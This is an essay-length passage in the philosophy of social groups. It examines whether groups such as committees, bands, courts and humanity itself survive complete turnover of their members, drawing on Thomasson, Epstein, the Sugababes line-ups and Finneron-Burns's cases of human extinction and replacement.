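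Strohmaier denies that a group can exist without members, because he adopts Fine's theory of embodiment and holds that a group needs a physical manifestation at every moment it exists. When a President dies and nobody has yet taken over, the office exists but there is no President. Likewise, he argues, the federal government had a place for a Supreme Court before October 1789, but no court yet filled it. He thinks people who disagree confuse the court as a type, which can exist without justices, with the token group that serves as the court.

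He extends the distinction to companies. If a company with no physical parts seems to own patents, he would say only that a token of that company would own them if one existed. Having to paraphrase such claims is a drawback of his view. His comparison with Presidents raises another problem. Successive Presidents are different people, so he needs a reason to say that a court that fills up again after a complete vacancy is the old token rather than a new one of the same type.

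Hanschmann thinks that a group could stop existing when it loses all its members and exist again when it gains new ones. In his example, the University of Delaware women's tennis team loses every player to graduation in May 2018 and recruits entirely new players in the autumn. We seem to accept such interruptions for bands. The Cars broke up in 1988 and released another album in 2011, and Hanschmann finds it implausible that the band existed throughout or that a different band made the album.

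This shows that we can explain the cases without memberless groups. Hanschmann also argues that we should avoid such groups, and published the argument in *Memberless social groups* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A group without members has no location, surface or mass, so it is immaterial.
2. Nothing is material at some times and immaterial at others.
3. So groups that can exist without members are always immaterial.
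4. Immaterial things cannot affect the material world.
5. But groups do affect it. For example, the Boston Red Sox won the World Series in 2004, and riots followed.

A defender of memberless groups might reply that a group inherits its effects from its members, much as a novel can be on a shelf because a copy of it is there. Hanschmann answers that the members would then do all the real causing. He thinks this would undermine List and Pettit's claim that we need to recognise group agents to understand the social world. His objection will not trouble someone who agrees with Hawley that a group causes something only if one of its members does.

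Step 2 is also open to doubt. Hanschmann assumes it because he knows of no plausible account or example to the contrary. A speaker at the 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy has since proposed an account that could count against it. The speaker argued that clubs, bands and teams can temporarily have no members, and that this is best explained by treating being a social group as a temporary property of institutions. The tennis team would then be an institution all year but a social group only while it had players, much as a person can be a student only in term time.

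On this proposal, as on Hanschmann's view, nothing is a social group while it has no members. The proposal also preserves Costigan's contrast between a team that is waiting for recruits and one that the university has abolished. But if the institution that has no players in July is the same thing that wins matches in October, the proposal's defenders probably have to reject step 2. Rejecting it seems no stranger than Hanschmann's view that a team can stop existing for the summer and return.

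The same dispute arises if Ana, Ben and Cho resign on Monday and their successors do not start until Tuesday.

| Account | Monday night | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Costigan | The committee exists without members | The same committee has new members |
| Strohmaier | There is a place for a committee, but no committee | A committee fills the place |
| Hanschmann | The committee does not exist | The same committee can exist again |
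| AAP speaker | The institution exists but is not a social group | The same institution is a social group again |

However we describe Monday night, no member links the old committee to the new one, so the link has to come from the charter and the people who treat it as binding.

### Who keeps the rules in force

In some groups, the people who keep the rules in force are all members. Suppose a book club has no legal status, and its rules are in force only because its members accept them. When Dev replaces Ana, Ben and Cho still accept the rule under which he joins. When Eli and Fay later replace Ben and Cho, Dev can accept the rule under which they join. The newcomers then uphold the rules, and they can also end the club by abandoning those rules.

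Sudden turnover is harder to account for. If the three old members name their successors and all leave at once, the newcomers are members only under the club's rules, but those rules are in force only if the club's members accept them. Perhaps the newcomers can become members and accept the rules at the same moment, but then three strangers who found the minutes of a defunct club could also declare themselves its members and start following its rules. To exclude the strangers, we have to say that the old members' choice of successors still binds after they leave. The speed of replacement can therefore matter when only a group's members uphold its rules, because in gradual replacement somebody already accepts the rules when each newcomer arrives.

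Ana's committee avoids the problem because the town upholds its charter. Outsiders can even be the only people who uphold a group's norms. *Speak no ill of the dead* (Kaspers, LiBrizzi et al., 2022) shows that the dead count as a social group if, as Thomasson proposes, a group is made one by the norms surrounding it. There are widespread norms about how to treat the dead, but only the living can uphold them.

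In Costigan's examples of empty groups, the group is kept in existence by people who are not members, such as a coach who is recruiting players or a public that respects the Constitution. It seems to follow, although Costigan does not say so, that if humanity includes everyone who can uphold a norm, nobody outside it could preserve it through a period without members, or vouch for an entirely new membership that arrived all at once. Insofar as humanity's existence depends on norms at all, its members must uphold them and pass them on to their successors. The overlap between generations has so far made this possible.

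The argument assumes that norms need people to keep upholding them. If a past founding were enough, people now dead could have established humanity's norms, but nobody founded humanity. The argument also assumes that everyone who can uphold a norm is a member. AI systems that could do so without belonging to humanity might preserve its norms after the last human had died. If they became members, there would again be no outsiders to uphold humanity's norms, which would depend on what its human and AI members accepted.

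## What counts as evidence that a group has survived

If Lasagni is right, Ana's committee ends when it starts to require unanimous votes, contrary to its charter. Nobody could detect the ending by watching Dev, Eli and Fay, who would still meet in the same room and award the same grants. Philosophers therefore test accounts of persistence mostly against judgements about cases. The complaint that the committee is breaking its own charter, which counts against Lasagni's view, rests on one such judgement. Pagano's arguments from Difference and Sameness start from the judgements that one group can have different members at different times and that two groups can have the same members at once.

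These judgements are weak evidence if only philosophers make them, or if people who say "it's the same committee" don't mean numerical identity.

### Two clubs with the same players

*Same people, different group* (Noyes, Keil and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies of how people think about organised groups. Ritchie, one of the four authors, has a theory that treats such groups as structured wholes. In the first four studies, participants judged groups with the same members but different roles and relations to be different groups. They did so even when the groups had the same function, so the same people playing chess together on Monday and on Tuesday could be two groups. The fourth study compared clubs with tables, and participants also distinguished tables made of the same parts by how those parts were arranged.

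In the fifth study, participants rated groups as existing in space and time, as concrete objects do. This conflicts with Costigan's view that organised groups are abstract, though he could reply that participants were picturing the members. In the sixth, participants judged one person exemplary as a member of one group and blameworthy as a member of another group with the same members. That result is weaker evidence, since someone can be an excellent mayor and a negligent member of parliament without being two people.

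The studies support the judgement behind the argument from Sameness. The puzzle of the replaced committee depends on the other judgement. Compare two principles:

1. If *x* and *y* have the same members, then *x* = *y*.
2. If *x* at an earlier time = *y* at a later time, then *x* and *y* have the same members at those times.

Participants rejected the first principle, but someone can consistently do that and still accept the second. A committee that outlives its members would be a counterexample to the second. Suppose groups are Fine's rigid embodiments, and Ana, Ben and Cho form both a committee and a chess club. These would be two different groups, but each would end on the day Ana left it. So people can tell two groups apart at one time without judging that one group has persisted.

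The results still have some bearing on persistence. If people think a group has a structure as well as members, they recognise something that could remain when the members leave. But this emphasis on structure could also mean that groups survive fewer changes. If a different arrangement of the same parts makes a different table, perhaps a reorganised committee is a different committee, though Fine and Hume would both deny this.

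Richardson (2022), in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*, explains such judgements without accepting them. He holds that groups are material things, and that two clubs with the same members only seem distinct because we think conflicting social norms govern them. The example of the Monday and Tuesday chess players does not refute him, because groups with different roles usually have different norms too, even if they have the same function. For example, Ana might decide who plays whom on Monday, and Ben on Tuesday. To test Richardson's explanation against Ritchie's, an experimenter would need two structures whose norms did not conflict.

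In *The Ontology of Social Groups*, Thomasson also appeals to norms but draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks people constitute a social group when norms unite them, so different norms can make the same people into two groups. Both philosophers would expect participants to say there are two clubs, so we cannot learn from the experiments whether the participants are right.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

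In *Normative Judgments and Individual Essence* (2017), Julian De Freitas, Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe described things that changed, including an imaginary nation, and asked participants whether the later thing was still the same one. Participants were more likely to say the nation remained the same if it had become more egalitarian than if it had become more discriminatory.

A second study found that the effect varied with participants' own values. Two more traced it to a belief that things are good in essence. Someone who believes this can think that a nation becomes what it always really was when it improves, and loses its true nature when it gets worse. When the researchers manipulated beliefs about essence directly, they found that those beliefs helped cause the effect.

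The citizens Aristotle described, who would not repay the tyrant's loans, may have thought this way. If they believed their city was good at heart, they could easily have disowned what it did under a tyrant.

If these answers concern numerical identity, they are a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary judgements, because a committee could escape its debts by becoming so corrupt that people no longer regarded it as the same committee. But the answers may concern qualitative identity. *Nothing Personal* (2018), by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, makes this criticism of similar research on persons. We say that a friend isn't the same person since her accident, but we don't believe that she is literally someone else. Likewise, someone who complains that this is not the country he grew up in does not believe that the earlier country has ceased to exist.

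De Freitas and his colleagues also varied the nation's character rather than its membership, so for evidence about replacement we can turn to a study of a boat. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (2020), David Rose, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked nearly 3,000 people in 22 countries about a case like Hobbes's two ships. Respondents disagreed about which ship was the original. The researchers concluded that people use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and weigh them differently. If people judge groups the same way, they could disagree about whether a group survives a complete turnover, even when every post and rule stays the same.

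None of these experiments involved a committee that had lost all its original members. A direct test would vary how quickly the members left and who chose their successors. Participants would answer separate questions about whether the later committee resembles the earlier one and whether it is the committee that made the promise.

### The founders of the Sugababes

The British pop group the Sugababes changed members in the same pattern as Ana's committee, and then the band's founders came back.

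| From | Name | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Sugababes | Siobhán Donaghy, Mutya Buena, Keisha Buchanan |
| 2001 | Sugababes | Heidi Range, Mutya Buena, Keisha Buchanan |
| 2005 | Sugababes | Heidi Range, Amelle Berrabah, Keisha Buchanan |
| 2009 | Sugababes | Heidi Range, Amelle Berrabah, Jade Ewen |
| 2012 | Mutya Keisha Siobhan | Siobhán Donaghy, Mutya Buena, Keisha Buchanan |
| 2019 | Sugababes | Siobhán Donaghy, Mutya Buena, Keisha Buchanan |

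Range, Berrabah and Ewen stopped performing together in 2011, and Ewen said in 2013 that the group had split up. By then the founders were working under their own first names. In 2019 they began using the original name again.

This is close to Hobbes's story, with the 2009 line-up as the repaired ship and the founders as the old planks put back together. If the group that Ewen joined and the group that the founders formed in 2012 were both the original group of 1998, they would be the same group as each other. But in 2012 they seemed to be two groups, with different members and names. So at most one was the original, though each had a claim. Philosophers call such cases fission.

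If a group is just its members, F is the original, because Donaghy, Buena and Buchanan are the same three people in 2012 as in 1998, whatever they call themselves. On this view, the original group lost its name in 2001, when Range arrived, and "Push the Button", a number one in 2005, was by a different group, although the founders now perform it. On Hawley's theory, a group is a sum that can change its parts, so it need not have ended in 2001, but usage determines which of the two lines of descent is the original group.

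A theory that treats a group as a succession of memberships includes both lines, one running from the founders to Ewen's line-up and the other breaking off in 2001 and resuming with the founders in 2012. A four-dimensionalist can say that these are two groups that share their earliest stages, but then there were already two groups in 1998, when everyone would have counted one. Wilhelm's later theory avoids this, because a momentary group can have counterparts in both lines. A fan who cares about voices and a lawyer who cares about contracts can then each be right to call a different later line-up "the same group". But the theory gives up strict identity between the 1998 group and either later one.

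Structuralists who require a structure to be continuously realised should favour R, because new singers filled the vacant places during the eleven years the founders spent apart. But if the places were open only to particular singers, as Lasagni suggests for Florence and the Machine, the group ended in 2001 and at best resumed in 2012.

To apply an account based on rules, we have to identify which rules mattered. Contracts and rights to the name may favour R until 2011, but owning the name does not make people the group, since the owner could sell it to three strangers. Recovering the name in 2019 therefore does not prove that the founders' group was the Sugababes in 2012, or even that it became the Sugababes in 2019. Hobbes's test does not settle the question either, because both groups could trace their performances to the founding in 1998.

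The events of 2019 can also be understood without fission. Perhaps there was one group all along, the 2009 members left it, and three former members rejoined after a long break. The return would then be another complete turnover. This is plausible only because R had stopped performing. If Range, Berrabah and Ewen had still been performing as the Sugababes when the founders returned, we would have had to choose which group was the original, or deny that either was.

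The singers' own opinions would not settle the matter. Tuomela proposed a criterion of group identity that relies partly on what members accept. According to *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, a later group is largely the same as an earlier one, on his criterion, if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. Its ethos, meaning roughly its defining goals and values, comes from the earlier group's ethos through a change that preserves a family resemblance and rests on collective acceptance.
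2. It is a causal descendant of the earlier group.
3. Its members collectively accept that the first two conditions hold.
4. They mutually believe that they accept this.

The paper objects that the criterion does not say whose acceptance the first condition requires. The paper suggests that, on the best interpretation, all members of the later group must accept the change. But then the criterion has a problem when a group splits. In the paper's example, a minority of a pro-life lobby gives up lobbying and tries to influence schools instead, without changing its view of abortion. Those who leave and those who stay might each accept that theirs is the original group, as might R and F. If both groups in such a split meet the criterion, it makes two different groups identical with one.

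*Institutional genidentity* looks for underlying social processes that carry institutions through continuous change. It adapts an idea of Kurt Lewin's that philosophers of biology have used to trace living things as they change. This approach runs into the same difficulty, because a process can branch.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a later thing is the same as an earlier one only if it continues the earlier one closely enough, and more closely than any rival does. He imagined that three members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, reached Istanbul during the Second World War and kept meeting. They had heard that the others were dead, so they believed they were the Circle. In 1945 they learned that nine other members had been meeting in America and continuing the same programme. Nozick judged that the American group was the Vienna Circle and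 the Istanbul group only an offshoot.

Nozick's theory avoids making both groups identical with the original, but it implies that whether the philosophers in Istanbul are the Vienna Circle depends on people an ocean away. Many philosophers find this kind of dependence intolerable in an account of persons. It is easier to accept for groups, because whether a committee exists already depends partly on whether a town recognizes its charter. Still, the theory needs a measure of closeness. In the Sugababes case, F is closer to the original in its members and R is closer in its unbroken succession, and the theory does not specify which should count for more.

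### Thomasson on the rules for group terms

According to Thomasson, much of the difficulty comes from looking for the wrong kind of answer. A term such as "committee" has application conditions, which must be met for the term to refer to something. If a department with the authority to do so appoints three people to a climate committee, and they accept, that is enough for the committee to exist. She compares this to putting a left glove and a right glove in a hat and taking out a pair. She also denies that rejecting the committee makes our theory simpler if we still accept the people, meetings and decisions that satisfy the conditions.

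Thomasson treats puzzles about groups and identity over time as the same kind of puzzle as those about ordinary objects. In her earlier book *Ordinary Objects* (2007), she held that terms have coapplication conditions, rules for when we may apply a term again to the same thing. If the rules for "committee" let us use the word for the same committee after an election has filled every post, and the town has held such an election, then the committee has survived and its survival needs no further explanation.

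This would justify Alfenus's appeal to what people think about legions and ships. If their opinions express the rules for "legion", metaphysicians have no further question to answer. People could still be wrong, because they might not have heard that the town dissolved the committee, or might misapply a rule they normally follow. For Thomasson, a survey can therefore provide evidence of the rules, but majority agreement does not make an answer true.

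Thomasson is more permissive about "social group" itself, which she regards as a technical term that we can define for different purposes, such as assigning responsibility, explaining patterns of income or exposing injustice. We already use terms for particular groups to guide how we act towards others and what we expect from them. A group can end when its norms fade, even if the people it covered remain. In the slaveholding American South, people with one African grandparent belonged to a social group with its own legal standing. Many people still have that ancestry, but she thinks the group no longer exists.

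Kaspers and colleagues agree that we can easily show that social groups exist, but think we still have to discover what they are. They take seriously the question of whether a group is anything over and above the individuals in it. They follow Daniel Korman, who separates the claim that it is easy to answer whether such things exist from the claim that there is nothing deeper to investigate. Thomasson makes both claims, and Korman argues that the second rests on a disputed theory of what "object" can mean. If the same distinction applies to persistence, the town can know that its committee has survived without knowing what its survival consists in.

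An opponent can reply that if English speakers had always applied the word "committee" only until the first resignation, Ana's departure would have ended "the committee" in their sense, but surely a habit of speech could not destroy what the town had set up. Thomasson can agree, because the rules of language determine which thing we are talking about, not what happens to it, whereas the town's practices can affect both. Dev would still have the right to sign letters if English speakers dropped the word "committee", but he might lose it if the town stopped treating the charter as binding.

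Those who believe in a further fact about survival also need a particular view of what exists. A philosopher who accepts a sum or an embodiment for each of the sixteen million sequences of members most likely needs usage to determine which of them "the committee" names. That philosopher may disagree with Thomasson about what exists but agree with her about how to find out whether the committee has survived. Others think that there are far fewer objects, and that one of them is a committee with its own lifespan, whatever the town's words and practices pick out. Their dispute with Thomasson over persistence is deeper, and they have to explain how we could ever learn what that lifespan is.

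### Cases that usage does not settle

The rules for "committee" developed in response to ordinary elections and resignations, and the rules for "band" may not determine whether R or F was the original. If persistence depends on such rules, there may be no fact about which was the original. In that case, someone who knew the whole history, including every contract, concert and change of singer, would have nothing left to find out. Further surveys could record which answer people prefer, but would not uncover one that the rules had already fixed.

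Hawley's supervaluational treatment is one way to reason about such a case. Suppose that some acceptable ways of making "the original Sugababes" precise pick out R and the rest pick out F. Then "R is the original" and "F is the original" are each neither true nor false. But "Either R or F is the original" and "R and F are not both the original" are true, because they hold on every acceptable way of making the name precise.

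The indeterminacy is harder to locate in the group itself. Gareth Evans argued against vague identity in *Can There Be Vague Objects?* (1978). Suppose it is indeterminate whether *a* = *b*. Then *b* has the property of being such that it is indeterminate whether it is *a*. But *a* lacks that property, since it is determinate that *a* = *a*. By Leibniz's Law, *a* and *b* are different, so the question has a definite answer after all. David Lewis pointed out that the argument fails if the names are imprecise, because we are then not attributing the property to any single thing. This suits Thomasson and Hawley, who can both say that our words do not pick out one history of the group.

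Other philosophers think there is an answer that we cannot know. Some of them take it to be a metaphysical fact that does not depend on how we use words. According to Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, usage does fix a sharp boundary for our terms, but in a way too complicated for us to trace. On that view, the lack of agreement about R and F reflects our ignorance and does not settle which was the original.

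Courts and creditors cannot wait for this dispute to end. If Ana's committee split into two, both claiming to be the original, the school would still want its grant. A judge could order one of them to pay, or divide the debt, based on who kept the money and what the charter implies about divisions. The judgement would be binding whether or not it matched a hidden fact about identity. If there is no such fact, the judge has decided the question rather than discovered the answer, and may have given the town a rule for using "the committee" in future. That rule could be fair or unfair to the school, but it would not show that anyone who had answered differently before the trial was wrong.

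## What kind of thing humanity is

Humanity has no charter like the one a judge could read to decide which of two committees owes a school money, and people use the word "humanity" in several ways. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, gives the examples of worrying about the survival of humanity, prosecuting crimes against it, and crying "oh, the humanity!" at a disaster. She argues that although we understand one another when we use the word, philosophers who write about human extinction show no clear agreement on what it means.

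Until we settle what kind of thing humanity is, we can't use any of the accounts of groups to work out whether it would survive a given change. To apply Fine's theory, we need a principle that picks out humanity's manifestation at each time. For Ritchie's, we need a structure for people to realise, and for Effingham's, we need to know who belongs at each moment. The town's charter supplied all of these for Ana's committee.

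### Everyone alive

According to Finneron-Burns, the Cambridge English Dictionary defines humanity as all living human beings collectively. Scientists apply "human" to the whole genus *Homo*, but every species in it except *Homo sapiens* died out long ago, so in practice the definition covers only living *Homo sapiens*. On this definition, humanity goes extinct when the last of them dies, as the dodo did.

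We can take the definition in two ways. If "humanity" names exactly the people alive at this moment, it lasts for less than a second, because the world has about four births and two deaths every second. Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, treats "us" roughly this way, as the sum of "me and each of you" rather than a structured social object. His argument is about what sort of thing each of us is, so this does it little harm, but a sum with fixed parts could not outlast the first death among us. Alternatively, "humanity" might refer at any time to whoever is alive then, as López de Sa proposes for "the Supreme Court". The word would then have something to refer to until the last person died.

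Some writers on extinction seem to treat humanity as something more than the particular people who belong to it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord writes that cooperation allowed early humans to form "something greater than ourselves". Finneron-Burns takes him to mean something that would be the same even if every person who has ever lived had been someone else. She remarks that humanity in this sense almost seems to be a corporate entity.

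Her disagreement with Johann Frick raises the same issue. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that we should sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks this doesn't commit us to increasing the number of people, because we can cherish a thing without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns replies that there can be more humans but not more instances of humanity, since on the dictionary's definition human beings living independently on several planets would still make up one humanity. So Frick's remark must be about humans. But if valuing humans gives us no reason to create more of them, we could value them properly and still let humanity die out. Frick told her he did not intend this implication.

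She adds that we can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without making more sphinxes, but humans die. Humanity is therefore more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the dead ones.

The comparison is good, and it also answers one of her own worries. She thinks that anyone who separates humanity from individual humans needs to explain how we could prolong humanity without creating more humans. But a forest is distinct from its trees, since it outlives each of them, and it still needs trees. Humanity could likewise be distinct from its members and still need to have some at all times.

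### One species with one history

Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual, in the logician's sense of a single particular thing, and that organisms are its parts, much as trees are parts of a forest. People had confused this sense of "individual" with the biologist's, which means an organism. Biologists had traditionally treated species as classes, like the class of gold atoms, to which anything with the right properties belongs.

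If he is right, *Homo sapiens* is a proper name, like "France". The species has no instances, which agrees with Finneron-Burns's point that there could not be more humanities. It also has no defining properties. Ghiselin compared the place of species in evolutionary theory to that of firms in economics. A species routinely replaces all of its organisms, and this is no more of a threat to it than complete turnover is to a firm.

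David Hull, in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), agreed that species must be historical entities, localised in space and time, to do what evolutionary theory requires of them. Evolution depends on inheritance, so a collection of similar creatures with separate origins could not evolve as a unit. *What is an individual*, a post on the blog *Evolving Thoughts*, argues that humanoids on a hypothetical planet, Arcturus V, would not be *Homo sapiens* even if they were biologically identical to us, because a species exists in only one place and period.

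A species can be an individual without being a mereological sum. In *The Biological and the Mereological*, Matthew Haber argues that philosophers who treat species as sums misunderstand the thesis that species are individuals, because biological parts and wholes often violate the axioms of mereology. The principle of extensionality, which seemed to imply that the committee ceased to exist when Dev replaced Ana, therefore need not apply to a species.

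A historical individual can branch, however. If settlers on Mars stopped having children with people from Earth, their descendants might in time become a separate species, which would be a case of fission like that of the Sugababes. Branching is less puzzling if a species is instead a group of lineages, each a sequence of reproducing entities, as Bradley Wilson proposes in *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*. Humanity would then be many lines of descent that we group together, and we might group them differently after the split.

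Both theories are about species, and neither implies that "humanity" names one. Someone could accept everything Ghiselin and Hull wrote and still think that "the survival of humanity" means the survival of something other than a species.

### Features that others might share

Humanity might instead be a feature group, to which people belong because they are human. The feature need not be anatomical. Epstein points out that philosophers widely take race and gender to depend on a person's social and historical relations, and being human could likewise depend on having human parents, which would exclude the humanoids of Arcturus V. The same people could then be both parts of a species and members of a feature group.

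Whether humanity is a species or a feature group would matter if there were ever a gap. Suppose every human being died, and a century later machines brought frozen embryos to term. According to Epstein, knowing which feature a group's members share does not tell us how the group persists. Some feature groups are continuous, and end as soon as nobody has the feature. Others are discontinuous, and can resume after an interruption. The children would therefore form a second humanity if humanity is a continuous group, but would belong to the first if it is a discontinuous one. If humanity is a species, the embryos' descent from earlier humans would presumably be enough to make the children part of it.

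Other writers define humanity by features that another species could have. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), takes humanity to be Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord uses the word "humanity" because human beings are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons, but he says it should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Sauchelli also quotes Hilary Greaves, who sees no cause for concern if our descendants evolve into a different species.

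These proposals still define humanity partly by its history. Bostrom's definition excludes intelligent aliens because they do not originate on Earth, and Ord's excludes them because we did not give rise to them. The two definitions would disagree if humans died out and, fifty million years later, octopuses evolved the intelligence to build cities. Taken literally, Bostrom's definition implies that humanity would have returned, since the octopuses would be Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord's definition excludes the octopuses because we would not have given rise to them.

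Sauchelli describes a more cautious extension, a property he calls *H*. Something has *H* if it is a *Homo sapiens* or a biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation can include being able to appreciate and develop our culture, as well as being descended from us. He thinks writers on the dangers of AI have particular difficulty defining "us", because their definition must include some of our descendants but exclude dangerous machines.

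### Families, trade and the missing offices

Humanity has no chair, treasurer or secretary. The Secretary-General of the United Nations holds office in an organisation of states, not in humanity. No procedure combines the judgements of eight billion people into a judgement by humanity as a whole. Humanity also resembles the group of all left-handed people in that a member's death leaves no position for a successor to fill.

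In the early version of her theory, Ritchie also held that the members of an organised group have collective intentions and choose to belong. Humanity does not meet these conditions either, but that is weaker evidence that it is not an organised group. Epstein objects that the conditions exclude many groups with an obvious structure. Members of a legislature often work against one another, and slaves on a plantation were part of a hierarchy they had not chosen to join.

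Some relations still tie human beings together. Everyone has parents, and nearly everyone learns a language from older people, lives by rules that others taught them, and depends on goods that strangers made. A structuralist could try to build a structure from these relations, perhaps with two nodes, *elder* and *child*, where elders rear and teach children, who later become elders. Fine allows a node to have many occupants, so billions of people could occupy these two. Both nodes would have been occupied without a break for as long as human beings have existed.

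This structure does not join people into one humanity, because they realise it in small clusters. Two families on opposite sides of the world each satisfy it even if they have no connection to each other. The committee's structure is different, because nobody can be its chair without standing in the right relations to the other two members.

Trade and shared norms join distant families today, but they have not always done so. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland for thousands of years, and during that time its people seem to have exchanged neither goods nor ideas with anyone else. They still belonged to the same humanity as everyone else because they shared ancestors with everyone else. If exchange were what made humanity one group, there would have been at least two humanities until European ships arrived, and hardly anyone would describe it that way.

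Humanity looks like a network that contains many organised groups, but it is not itself organised in the way a court or a committee is. Descent connects the whole network, while teaching, trade and norms make some parts of it more closely connected than others.

### Generations that start from scratch

Frick imagines a case in which little more than descent connects one generation to the next. As Finneron-Burns reports it, human beings continue to exist, but in separate generations, each of which starts from nothing and doesn't know that the previous one existed. Frick accepts that our species would survive, but he thinks that much of what we call humanity would be gone.

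The case is somewhat contrived, since infants cannot bring themselves up, but it usefully separates biological from cultural succession. The closest equivalent for the committee would be if Ana, Ben and Cho burned the minutes and the charter before resigning, and three newcomers then invented the roles of chair, treasurer and secretary for themselves. We would probably say that the newcomers had started another committee. Frick's verdict on humanity is milder, since he says that a lot is lost but not that humanity ends with each generation and a new one begins.

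Finneron-Burns suggests that the missing element is people's connection to past and future people, including knowledge of what those people have done or will do. Requiring knowledge is too demanding, since we know almost nothing about any particular person who lived forty thousand years ago, yet nobody thinks this divides us from them in the way Frick's generations are divided. We are connected to them by a chain of generations, each of which learned to speak and make tools from the one before. Nobody has to remember the whole chain, just as nobody on the committee in year 4 has to have met Ana.

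People also care about the later generations in this chain. According to an essay in the New Statesman (2020), Samuel Scheffler holds that we are already committed to the existence of posterity as part of a procession of generations that includes us. He takes the despair most people would feel at humanity's imminent extinction as an example of this commitment. Frick's generations could hardly think of themselves as part of a procession, since for all they know they are the first.

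This explains why their situation strikes us as a loss, but it does not establish that humanity has ended, because a group can lose something precious and still exist. An orchestra whose players have forgotten its history is worse off, but it is still the same orchestra. Frick's case alone therefore does not prove that humanity needs a chain of teaching to persist.

### Three catastrophes and a replacement

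Finneron-Burns uses four cases to argue that humanity is more than all living humans. In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but cannot rebuild the population. She suspects most people would ask what the point was, and nobody who works to prevent extinction would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived. She says humans are not extinct in this case, but humanity seems to be over.

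In *The Stupid Virus*, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. The population remains large and biologically human, but people can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. If we judge that humanity has not survived, we must think humanity includes some human abilities and achievements as well as human bodies. She compares this with a view Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress. Anyone who holds that view should think the virus just as bad as extinction.

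In *Hell on Earth*, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. People can still reason, but none of them flourish. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would say humanity had not survived in this case either.

These cases suggest that humanity consists of human abilities, achievement and flourishing rather than human beings. Her fourth case tests this idea. Human beings upload their minds to computers, or artificial intelligence becomes conscious, and no *Homo sapiens* remain. The machines are cultured, feel emotions and make scientific discoveries. They may live longer than we do, without disease or physical pain. If humanity consists of abilities, achievement and flourishing, it continues without any humans. Bostrom and Ord seem willing to accept this, and Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that we should bring about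 such a replacement.

Finneron-Burns does not accept it. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that humanity ends in all four cases.

| What humanity is | Last Man Standing | Stupid Virus | Hell on Earth | Uploads or conscious AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living *Homo sapiens*, or the species | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Ends, if intelligence requires reason | Survives | Survives |
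| Human abilities, achievement and flourishing | Ends | Ends | Ends | Survives |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

She thinks humanity ends even though the virus leaves everyone's body intact, so her definition has to explain why bodies matter. To do this, she takes a distinction between objective and subjective value from Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. Objectively, it makes no difference whether humans or robots write the music, but it may matter to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with other humans.

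Sauchelli objects that the fact that something may matter to us is not yet a good reason to choose one policy over another, and that we would need a strong enough reason to think this kinship should matter. Finneron-Burns could reply that some attachments need no further support. Parents may care more about their own children without having to show that those children are better than other people's. But we do ask for reasons when people use kinship to decide who counts, as when someone feels it only for his own nation.

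Our kinship with other humans also does not establish that only humans can belong to humanity. If we are right to want human beings to be the ones who make music and do science, we would lose something if machines replaced us. But this preference need not make being human a condition of membership, just as a town can strongly prefer local people on its committee without requiring members to live there. The appeal to kinship also makes the definition of humanity depend on whose feelings we consult, since people who felt as close to uploads as to other humans would have no such reason to exclude them.

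The catastrophe cases raise a different difficulty. Suppose the virus wears off after thirty years, and the next generation can speak and reason. If humanity ended when the virus struck, either it has come back or a second humanity has begun. Finneron-Burns's definition does not settle which, because it gives conditions for humanity to exist but not for it to be the same humanity over time. It would be more natural to say that humanity had been ill and recovered, but that is true only if humanity existed throughout.

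In *Last Man Standing*, she counts humanity as extinct because the survivors are unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific and cultural progress. This requirement is also hard to apply to the past. For most of its history, *Homo sapiens* lived in small populations whose way of life changed very slowly. A strict reading might imply that humanity began long after human beings did, and that it could cease to exist in a sufficiently bad century.

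Finneron-Burns also objects to the simple definition because nobody can say how many humans it takes to make up humanity. But forests have no minimum number of trees either, and her own definition does not specify how much flourishing is enough, so this vagueness is no reason to prefer one definition to the other.

### What humanity is and what people value in it

Epstein's method of describing groups makes the question more precise. He begins with kinds, because being the same group always means being the same group *of some kind*. Eight billion people might be a species, a feature group and a chain of generations all at once, so we must say which we mean before we ask whether "the group" has survived. He then fills in four profiles for each kind.

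The construction profile states how a group of that kind comes to exist, what keeps it in existence, who makes it up at a given time, and what is enough for two such groups to be one and the same. For three of the candidates, it might look like this:

| | The species | A feature group | A chain of generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It begins when | A population splits off as a separate species | Someone first has the feature | People first hand down a way of life |
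| It continues while | The line of descent continues | Someone has the feature or, if gaps are allowed, will have it later | Each generation learns from an earlier one |
| At any time it consists of | The organisms then alive in that line | Everyone who then has the feature | Everyone who has then inherited that way of life |
| Two are the same if | They have the same origin | They would have the same members in every possible situation | They belong to the same chain |

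The last row may be the least important. Epstein points out that when there can be only one group of a certain kind, any two stages of that kind of group (its membership at one moment and at another) are stages of the same group. If there can be only one humanity, we can show that the humanity of the future is ours just by showing that those who are around then make up a humanity at all. The dispute is then about the third row, where the definitions disagree about who belongs.

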